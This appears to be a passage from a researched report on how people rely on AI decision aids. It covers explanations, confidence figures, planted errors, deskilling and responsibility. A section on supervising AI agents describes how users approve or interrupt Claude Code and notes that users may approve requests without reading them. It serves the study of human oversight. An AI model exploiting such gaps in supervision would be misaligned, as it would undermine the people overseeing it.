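People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but their ratings of trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) therefore slightly overstates the result when it summarises this research as finding that the most effective designs were also the least popular. The clearer finding is that people who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse on the meals it got wrong. This correlation could mean that liking the AI made people careless, or that people who missed its mistakes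 had less reason to dislike it.

The half of participants who most enjoyed demanding thinking rated the forcing designs significantly lower on trust and preference, even though they seemed to benefit more from them. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised this group's share of fully correct answers, which included the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be due to chance. Both halves became much better at finding the ingredient to remove.

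*Who Goes First?* (2022), a later experiment with professionals, found a similar drawback. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They also found the advice less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an opinion first did not slow them down. Deciding first therefore makes people more independent, which is valuable when they are good at the task or the tool is poor, but can be harmful when the tool is better than they are.

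### Explanations

Showing people how a tool reached its answer may not help them catch its errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested explanations from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They used three sets of questions, including judging whether reviews were positive and answering logic questions from a law-school entrance exam. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

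Fischer describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians chose treatments for depression less accurately when a system gave them a wrong recommendation with an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can help in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They ran five experiments with 731 people, mostly on finding the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it. A difficult maze takes a long time to solve, but people can easily follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs through a wall. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze. They made little difference in easy mazes, where people could find the exit almost as quickly themselves.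 People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the rewards for accuracy were larger.

This largely reconciles the two sets of results. A useful explanation lets a person confirm or reject an answer with less work than it would take to find it herself. Highlighting the word "wonderful" in a review doesn't save her much work, since she still has to read the review to know whether the writer was being sarcastic. An argument for one answer to a logic question still leaves her to work through the others. An officer can easily check a passport gate's decision by looking at the two photos it compared, but not by reading a list of how much weight it gave to the eyes and the chin, because the weights don't show whether the faces match.

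Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tested an explanation more like that list. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. People who saw these explanations found the AI more transparent. Transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one, but also with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which went along with more such switches. Transparency brought no comparable change in how often people accepted the AI's correct advice.

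The researchers assigned the explanations at random but measured trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task. People may have reported more trust in the AI because they had often followed it, so the experiment doesn't establish that trust caused the switches. It does suggest why an explanation can fail to help people even when they understand it.

A language model's errors are harder to catch because it can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

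Jain and colleagues found a similar difference between arguments and evidence on the 280 sentences about which their fact-checking AI was least confident. Without help, workers were right about 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had misjudged. When they saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, these figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. The evidence clearly helped on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others, where the gain was too small to be statistically significant. When workers also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right about 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly but did significantly worse than unaided workers on the rest.

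They also tried showing workers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. This neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the workers ignored both. Fischer cites a 2023 study in which doctors saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. The doctors liked being made to reflect, but their accuracy didn't improve. Fischer proposes a system that instead asks doctors questions, such as whether a headache is really the relevant symptom, but he doesn't yet know how many questions they would tolerate.

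Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that workers under time pressure and productivity targets will defer to a tool even when they could check its explanation, if checking takes too long. This fits the maze experiments, where effort mattered as much as the explanation itself.

### Confidence figures and warnings

A tool can show how likely it is to be right in each case, so that people know where to look harder. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that showing an AI's confidence helped people match their trust to its accuracy but did not improve their decisions. People who know an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one. Showing confidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Workers who saw the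 verdict and confidence of Jain's AI did worse than workers without help on the sentences the AI misjudged, even though its confidence was never above 62% and matched its accuracy fairly well.

Describing the kinds of case in which a tool fails gives people more information they can use. Cabrera and colleagues' notes on such failures helped people identify birds, but the people judging hotel reviews made poor use of notes that were practically instructions to reverse the AI's answer. A warning probably needs to include what to do as well as where the tool goes wrong, for example "on reviews this short, decide for yourself".

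Warnings are also easy to misread when what a tool looks for is rare. Suppose a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result have it, because false alarms among healthy women far outnumber the detected cancers. Telling a doctor that about 7 in every 100 alarms are real would be more useful than labeling the test "90% accurate", which would mislead her about a positive result.

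Designers also have to consider which wrong answers a tool tends to give. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients in Europe had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw an AI's advice and could change their minds. Everyone used two versions of the AI, each of which diagnosed 30 patients correctly and 30 incorrectly. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue far too often.

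| | Balanced AI | AI biased towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

With the biased version of the AI, people rejected more of the wrong advice but also nearly all of the right advice. They seem to have noticed that it diagnosed dengue too often and stopped trusting it. Yet as the session went on, they began to diagnose dengue more often themselves, even before they saw its advice, so distrusting the AI did not fully protect them from its bias.

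The 12% figure is low partly because of how the researchers built the test. They told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, but drew the patients from a dataset with as many dengue cases as colds. A participant who rejected a dengue diagnosis because the disease is rare was reasoning well from what she knew, but the researchers often counted her as wrong. An agency that warns staff about base rates has to make sure the rates apply to the cases they see, especially if it has already routed the easy cases elsewhere.

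### Planted errors

People miss rare things partly because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Airports deal with this by using threat image projection software, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software then notifies the screener that she caught or missed a test image. This gives her more threats to find and her employer a record of how many she catches.

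An agency could do the same with a passport gate's errors. Suppose that for every 1,000 travellers, the gate admits one impostor and the agency adds 19 invented cases in which the gate approves a face that doesn't match. The officer sees about 20 errors per 1,000 cases, so the gate seems 98% reliable to her when it is really 99.9% reliable. The added cases don't let more impostors through, because the software keeps a record of which ones it planted. The agency keeps the better tool and gets some of the vigilance that Zerilli and colleagues expect people to show with a plainly inferior one.

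Planted errors can also lead an officer to stop more genuine travellers. If they make the gate seem 98% reliable and she can't tell them from real errors, she will reasonably override it when what she sees is about 50 times as likely if the gate is wrong as if it is right. For real travellers, that threshold should be about 1,000 times if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people who see more targets mostly become readier to report one, without getting better at telling targets from harmless objects. That change is worthwhile in bomb searches, where a miss is far worse than a second look at a bag, but not in decisions where both mistakes do similar harm.

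Planting errors only during training or short practice sessions may reduce this drawback. Wolfe's group found that brief periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a better standard for deciding whether a target was present afterwards, when targets were rare. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced failures of a diagnostic aid while training on a simulated process plant. They later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people learn more from experiencing a failure than from reading that failures happen.

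Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or people will learn to spot only the planted ones. Even if they don't make people more vigilant, planted errors help measure how many errors people catch. ACC, for example, can't tell whether its staff find few wrong acceptances because the software makes few or because the staff miss many. Adding invented invalid claims to those the staff check would show what share they catch.

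### A second checker

In Skitka's second experiment, pairs of students were no better at catching a tool's errors than students working alone. Students missed an average of 31% of the unannounced events, so pairs would have missed only about 10% if their members had missed events independently. But the second student also had to do 75 multiplication problems, meant to represent a co-pilot's other duties, and only the first could press the buttons.

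Another likely reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) tested this with automation. People who shared the monitoring with a partner checked the automation less than people who did it alone, and having a second person brought no advantage.

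Results are better when people judge separately and somebody combines their answers. On the difficult sentences in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, individual workers who saw the evidence were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority answer of several workers was right 84.5% of the time. No worker could leave the checking to another, because each had to give an answer. This method requires several people to do the same work.

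An agency that wants two officers to check a gate should therefore have each record an answer before seeing the other's. It should also keep the two records separate, because people loaf less when others can identify their contribution. Each officer then answers for the accuracy of their own decisions, which is the form of accountability that worked for the students Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied.

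### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies by how well the evidence supports using them to catch a tool's errors, taking account of the right answers they may cost:

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Tested outside experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that makes an answer cheap to check | Good, from several tasks including work with language models | Benefit can fade with practice | Indirectly, by Allegheny's hotline |
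| Independent judgments, combined afterwards | Good for accuracy in general, thinner for catching a tool's errors | Labour | Yes, in breast screening, but mostly without AI |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Fairly good that people follow fewer wrong answers, poor that overall accuracy improves | People also reject right advice | No, though radiologists have taken part |
| Experience of failures, including planted ones | Moderate, from small or indirect experiments | More false alarms | Airports use it, but routine use is not a controlled test |
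| Accountability for accuracy | Mixed: it helped students but not pilots | Probably time, and perhaps needless overrides | No, only in simulators |
| Confidence figures and warnings | Mixed, and better for specific warnings than for general figures | Can lend authority to wrong answers | No |
| Explanations that are hard to check | Mostly negative | More trust in wrong answers | No, though clinicians have taken part |
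| A second person watching the same tool | Negative | Labour, and less effort from each person | No |

Checkable evidence's place at the top of the ranking is less secure than it looks. Allegheny's staff could compare a faulty score with a family's records, but they weren't randomly assigned access to those records, so the case only suggests that such evidence helps in ordinary work. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the benefit disappeared as workers gained practice, and by then seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

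## What if it is unclear, or changes, which of the two is better?

To choose between handing over a sub-decision and sharing it, an organisation has to know whether the system is better at it than the staff are. An agency can find this out for a passport gate by testing it, because the gate does only one thing. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT does many things, and a user can move from something it does well to something it does badly within one conversation. Its developer may also replace the underlying model a few months later.

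### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an early demonstration of this, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group that was first described in 2023. About half planned the launch of a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise the head of a hypothetical company on which of its brands could grow most.

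The researchers built the brand problem so that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would get it wrong without a good deal of human guidance. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. In each half, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write instructions for it. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives these averages:

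| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand problem: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand problem: coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand problem: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the AI handled the numbers in the brand problem correctly, missed the crucial point in the interviews, and then wrote up the result well. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the write-ups of consultants with AI more highly than those of consultants without it, even when the recommendation was wrong. A manager reading such a report can't tell from the quality of the argument whether somebody should have checked it.

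The overview was meant to help people use the AI, but consultants who received it were right less often than those who had only the AI. This difference of about 10 points could be due to chance. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the difference between having the AI and not having it.

The experiment shows that skilled people can do worse with an assistant than without one on a task much like their normal work. It can't show how often this happens, because it included only one such problem, which the researchers had designed for the purpose. Different consultants worked on the shoe and the brand, so the experiment also doesn't test whether good results on one task make people trust an assistant too much on the next.

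Which of the two is better also depends on the person. On the shoe tasks in the Harvard Business School study, consultants who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier task without AI improved by 31% when they used it, compared with 11% for the top half. Some of that gap is probably regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next. Still, the same assistant can easily be better than a new employee and worse than a more experienced colleague.

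### What stronger models have changed

Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring a task within AI's abilities at any time. Ethan Mollick, who worked on the experiment, writes in One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* that until recently models could not do very hard mathematics, for example. When he wrote, they were still bad at some fairly simple visual puzzles and at running a vending machine. Such lists go out of date quickly, and the numbers from the brand problem are weak evidence about current models.

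People's beliefs about AI also go out of date, which can lead them to trust it too little or too much. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't do arithmetic may still be checking work that no longer needs checking. Someone who has just seen a chatbot solve a hard mathematical problem may trust it with a task that looks easier but isn't.

Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be no easier to find. Suppose a report has ten parts and an assistant gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. About 65% of its reports will contain an error, so a reader has good reason to look for one. If the assistant improves to 99%, only about 10% will. Readers who look for errors will then usually find none, and they still won't know which of the ten parts to check.

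### Patients with a chatbot

The consultants knew their own field, whereas *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK on health decisions. Each participant read one or two medical scenarios as if they were the patient, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had drawn up the lists of relevant conditions.

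The researchers randomly gave participants one of three language models or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave each complete scenario directly to the models:

| | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model named one when talking to a participant | Model alone chose the right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
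| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, and 69% of the time when a participant described it. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant added more later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek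 emergency care.

Participants often left relevant conditions out of their answers even when the model had suggested them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, 39% of them correct, which is barely better than choosing from the model's suggestions at random. A participant who listed everything the model suggested would have named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, twice as often as participants did.

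Because one correct condition was enough, listing more conditions made a correct score more likely, which may exaggerate the gap between people and models. The results for the course of action don't have this problem. GPT-4o alone was right 65% of the time, and its users did no better than people who had no model.

In the terms of Zerilli and colleagues, the models were superior at working out what was wrong from a full description. But the participants had to choose which symptoms to report, a sub-decision that a doctor makes for the patient by asking questions. A system tested on complete descriptions can therefore look superior at a task that, in practice, begins with a person who doesn't know what to mention.

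Testing with real users seems to have no easy substitute. The models' scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do with them. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully than someone reading about one. The conversations also took place in 2024, and a newer model may be better at asking about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. But Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether models' higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

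### How an answer sounds

One participant in the medical study explained a decision by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". People who can't check an answer have little else to judge it by, but a model's wording may be a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can tell when a language model is right. Participants read models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They overestimated the models' accuracy. A language model also assigns probabilities to possible answers, which researchers can use to measure its confidence regardless of how confident its text sounds. These probabilities matched the models' accuracy more closely than participants' estimates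 did, and were better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in an answer without making them any better at telling whether it was right. When the researchers had the models word their explanations to fit their probabilities, for example by expressing uncertainty, participants' confidence became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

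The wording of an answer affects how people divide the work. A confident paragraph suggests that the user can leave that part to the assistant, and a hedged one suggests that she should look into it herself. If the assistant sounds equally sure of everything, she needs another way to decide what to check. Developers can partly control how much users check by changing how long and how confident the answers are.

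### When do people leave an answer to an AI?

Most experiments show people an AI's answer and ask whether they accept it. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) also studied whether people would let an AI answer for them without first seeing its answer. They organised quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before each round, a team picked two agents, knowing only their nicknames and how they had played so far.

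In the first kind of question, an agent could answer for the team unless the team had muted it. This is complementary allocation, since nobody checks the answer. The second kind is a shared sub-decision, because the team gave its own answer, saw both agents' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and then made a final choice.

Teams mostly muted agents that had recently done badly. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team asked to mute it immediately. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. The researchers estimate that these teams got 79% of the benefit they could have had by knowing in advance how every agent would answer.

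Their timing was poor, though. They muted agents too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, and the early mutes came about ten questions too soon in a game of 20. Some of these errors are unavoidable. An agent that is right 70% of the time will give two wrong answers in a row 9% of the time, and a team that has seen only a few of its answers can't tell whether the agent is unreliable or the mistakes were chance.

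On shared questions, the teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 59% for an agent chosen at random. Their final answers were right 82% of the time. Following the better of their two agents on each question would have given 78%, so this is a clear case of synergy. But the organisers deliberately chose questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses. The teams also had a second chance to discuss each question, which may have helped by itself.

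One of the researchers watched recordings to see why teams changed their answers. The most common reason, in 55% of cases, was that the two agents agreed. The players' own knowledge accounted for 35%, and the agents' stated confidence for only 2%. The players were right to ignore stated confidence, because choosing by it when people and agents disagreed was little better than guessing. The agents had different builders, so a stated confidence of 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another.

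An agent that agreed with a team could also mislead it. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. If an organisation gives its staff a second AI as a safeguard, that AI may often confirm what they already thought.

The players improved with practice. When their agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% by the end. Each round had a different theme, so easier questions may explain part of the rise. The players also had much better conditions for learning than most users of AI, because they worked with the agents for hours and could see them succeed or fail. A patient who asks a chatbot about a headache, for example, may never find out whether its answer was right.

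### When the system changes

People's knowledge of a system can become wrong when its maker updates it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that a more accurate version can make people and AI less accurate together if it makes new mistakes in cases where users had learned to trust the old version.

Suppose a passport gate gets 90 of every 100 travellers right, and all ten of its errors involve men with beards. An officer who has noticed this checks every bearded man and corrects all ten errors. A new version of the gate makes only six errors, three on bearded men and three on travellers with glasses. The officer still checks only bearded men and misses the other three errors. The gate's accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%, but the accuracy of the gate and officer together has fallen from 100% to 97%.

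A system can also get worse without anyone changing it, because the cases it handles have changed. ACC would notice this from its weekly checks of random claims. A person who asks a chatbot a new question each day has no comparable record.

### When people lose practice

People's skills change as well. Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer use, and a study of colonoscopy offers some evidence that this can happen to doctors who use AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen.

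In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with it and some without it. The researchers compared the examinations without AI from the three months before the change and the three months after:

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
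|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in the examinations without AI is large, and all 19 doctors were experienced. The fall is consistent with the doctors having come to rely on the AI to find growths.

But this was an observational study, and other things may have changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for some differences between the two groups. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced (last row of the table), although randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection. Something other than lost skill may therefore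 explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough for them to change where they look.

A better study would randomly give AI to some doctors and not others, then test both groups without it. Clinics could also track their own staff's skills. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular tests with the AI switched off. They divide the change in a person's unaided performance by the time between tests to get the rate at which the person is gaining or losing skill. They have tried this only in a computer simulation.

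Measuring the rate in one doctor would be difficult. A doctor who normally finds adenomas in 25% of patients could easily find them in anywhere from 12% to 38% of a sample of 40 by chance. To detect a fall of 6 points reliably, a clinic would need roughly 800 examinations before the change and 800 after. The clinic could pool the results of all its doctors, but then it would not know which of them had lost skill. A test using standard images with known answers would need fewer cases, though doctors may pay more attention when they know they are being tested.

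How much lost practice matters depends on what the organisation still needs people to do. If a system is better than a doctor, never fails, and nobody has to check it, she can forget how to do its part of the work without harming patients. If she shares the task with the system, she needs the skill every day. She also needs the skill if the clinic may one day have to work without the system or judge whether a replacement is good enough.

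### Supervising agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files, running programs and sending messages. A single task can involve hundreds of steps, each a sub-decision. The user can share all of these sub-decisions by approving each step before the agent takes it, or can monitor the agent by letting it work and interrupting it when something looks wrong.

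Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between two messages from the user.)

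Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each of the agent's steps to watching it and stepping in. That makes sense, because a user who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often, and people who distrusted it probably gave up long before their 750th session. The figures also come from the company that sells the product and describe mostly programmers.

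More importantly, these figures don't measure how well users supervise the agent. For that, we would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes users stopped, and what share of its good steps.

The same problem applies to approvals. According to a 2026 Anthropic post about Claude Code's auto mode, users accept 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This could be because users read the requests carefully and nearly all are harmless, or because users click "yes" without reading. Researchers could distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether users catch them. There is reason to worry that users stop reading, because harmful requests may be rare. If one request in 200 is harmful and a session contains 100 requests, a user will see a harmful one only once every two sessions on average.

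A user who approves an agent's steps one at a time can also miss how a step depends on earlier ones. Deleting a folder, for example, is safe only if the agent has already copied its contents, but the request to delete looks the same either way. To judge the request, the user has to remember or check what the agent did earlier.

The agent can help with supervision by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Anthropic found that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This is a form of routing by confidence, so it misses mistakes the agent is confident about. Users can still catch some of those if the result is easy to test. A programmer can run the finished program and undo the changes if it fails, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent to a customer.

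## Who is responsible for a sub-decision that is handed over or shared?

If a passport gate admits an impostor, the blame could fall on the officer beside it, the agency that installed it or the company that built it. Who is responsible depends partly on the kind of responsibility. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions contributed to the outcome. Moral responsibility is whether the person deserves blame or praise for it. Legal responsibility is whether a court or regulator can punish them, make them pay or order them to change something.

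A person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, add role responsibility, the duties that an organisation gives someone, and warn that a person can have a large role and very little influence. For example, an officer's job may be to sign off every admission with no evidence beyond the gate's answer.

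### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer, who are engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure causal responsibility with entropy, a quantity from information theory. Let X be the person's action and Y the system's output. The entropy H(X) is how uncertain an observer is about the person's action, in bits. It is 1 bit if an officer admits half of all travellers and stops the other half, and zero if she admits everyone. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's output. The person's share is:

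H(X|Y) / H(X)

Suppose "match" and "no match" are equally common, and the officer follows the gate equally often whichever answer it gives. H(X) is then 1 bit, and her share depends only on how often she follows the gate:

| Share of answers she follows | Her share of causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 60% | 0.97 |
| 50% | 1 |

An officer who follows the gate 95% of the time has a share of 0.29. Her share is higher than 0.05, the fraction of answers she changes, because the measure also counts the observer's uncertainty about which answers those will be.

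Douer and Meyer calculated the share of responsibility a person would have if they knew exactly how good the system was, used it perfectly and had the same priorities as its designers. Their example is a weapon that classifies targets, where d' measures how well the person or the system tells targets from non-targets. The person's share falls below 20% when the system's d' is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when the system's d' is more than three times the person's. Douer and Meyer conclude that a government can keep a person "in the loop" and still leave that person with almost no influence.

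### Two experiments with students

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) studied how people behave by having 60 students play factory inspectors. Each item was a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed whether a system had classified the item as defective, and the student then accepted or rejected it. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective items overlapped so much that they could reach a d' of only 1 by themselves, or about 69% accuracy. The others could reach 2.3, or about 87%. Every student worked with a weak system, with a d' of 1, and a strong one, with a d' of 2.3.

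| Student | System | Share with the best use of the system | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap is in the second row, where weak students relied too little on a superior system and so took on more causal responsibility than was optimal. "Optimal" refers only to accuracy and the points the students could earn. With the system, they reached a d' of 2.0, but they would have reached 2.3 by always obeying its light. If the two answers had been equally common, the optimal share of 12% would correspond to following the system about 98% of the time, and the students' share of 46% to following it about 90% of the time. In that case, roughly eight extra overrides per 100 items would account for the difference.

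In the second experiment, 30 students with weak ability used two strong systems. One was set up to match the students' priorities, and their share with it was 43%, again far above the optimal 12%. The other was set up so strongly to avoid missing defects that it flagged nearly all the defective items and 65% of the good ones. The students' share with this system was 85%, compared with an optimal 73%. A person can therefore have good reason to keep a large share of a decision even when a system is better at telling the cases apart, because its designers may have set it up to avoid a different kind of mistake.

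The students also rated how much they had contributed. Their average ratings followed their measured shares closely, but depended most on how good they thought the system was. The task was simple, gave immediate feedback and harmed no one, so these ratings are weak evidence about how responsible a judge or a doctor would feel.

### What the measure leaves out

The formula measures how well an observer could predict the person's action from the system's output, which can differ from the system's influence on the person. Suppose an officer and the gate are each right 97.5% of the time, with independent errors, and the officer never sees the gate's answers. They will agree about 95% of the time, so the formula gives her a share of 0.29 even though she made every judgment herself. The figure reasonably measures what she adds to the gate, but it would be a poor reason to blame her less for her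 mistakes.

The measure also does not reflect the quality of the person's contribution. An officer who decides by tossing a coin has a share of 1, and one who always does the opposite of the gate's recommendation has a share of 0.

If an officer stops looking at faces and approves everything the gate approves, her share also falls to zero, but she may deserve blame for that neglect. Comparing the two columns of shares in the table helps to detect such cases. If the best use of the evidence would give an officer a share of 47% and her actual share is 5%, she is contributing much less than she could. The agency would then have to find out whether she is careless or has too little time.

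The share is an average over many cases. Douer and Meyer say that it doesn't settle who was responsible for a particular past event, which is usually what a court wants to know. The formula also leaves out the designers and managers who set up the arrangement.

### Do people feel responsible when they have no choice?

An organisation can limit people's influence by removing options that software classifies as unsafe. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects how responsible people feel in *Don't blame me*. They had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and they could also reject them all. The right action was always available, except in the last situation, where every action led to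 a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with one option felt less responsible than people in the other groups, and felt that they understood the crash less and had done less to cause it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Only the group with one option made more accurate decisions, so no arrangement in this experiment both improved accuracy and kept people feeling responsible. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (2024), reports that people who had a choice also felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful.

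Having a choice seems to have made people feel responsible for the last crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. But people with more options had also made more mistakes with earlier drones, and some may have been thinking of those drones when they answered.

Faas and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by adding a useless second option, so that operators feel responsible for decisions they don't really make. An organisation might be tempted to do this because, in earlier experiments, holding students accountable made them check automation more carefully. It would gain some vigilance at most, and if something went wrong, its operators would blame themselves even though they had no real choice.

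### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. "Moral Crumple Zones", a 2019 paper by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

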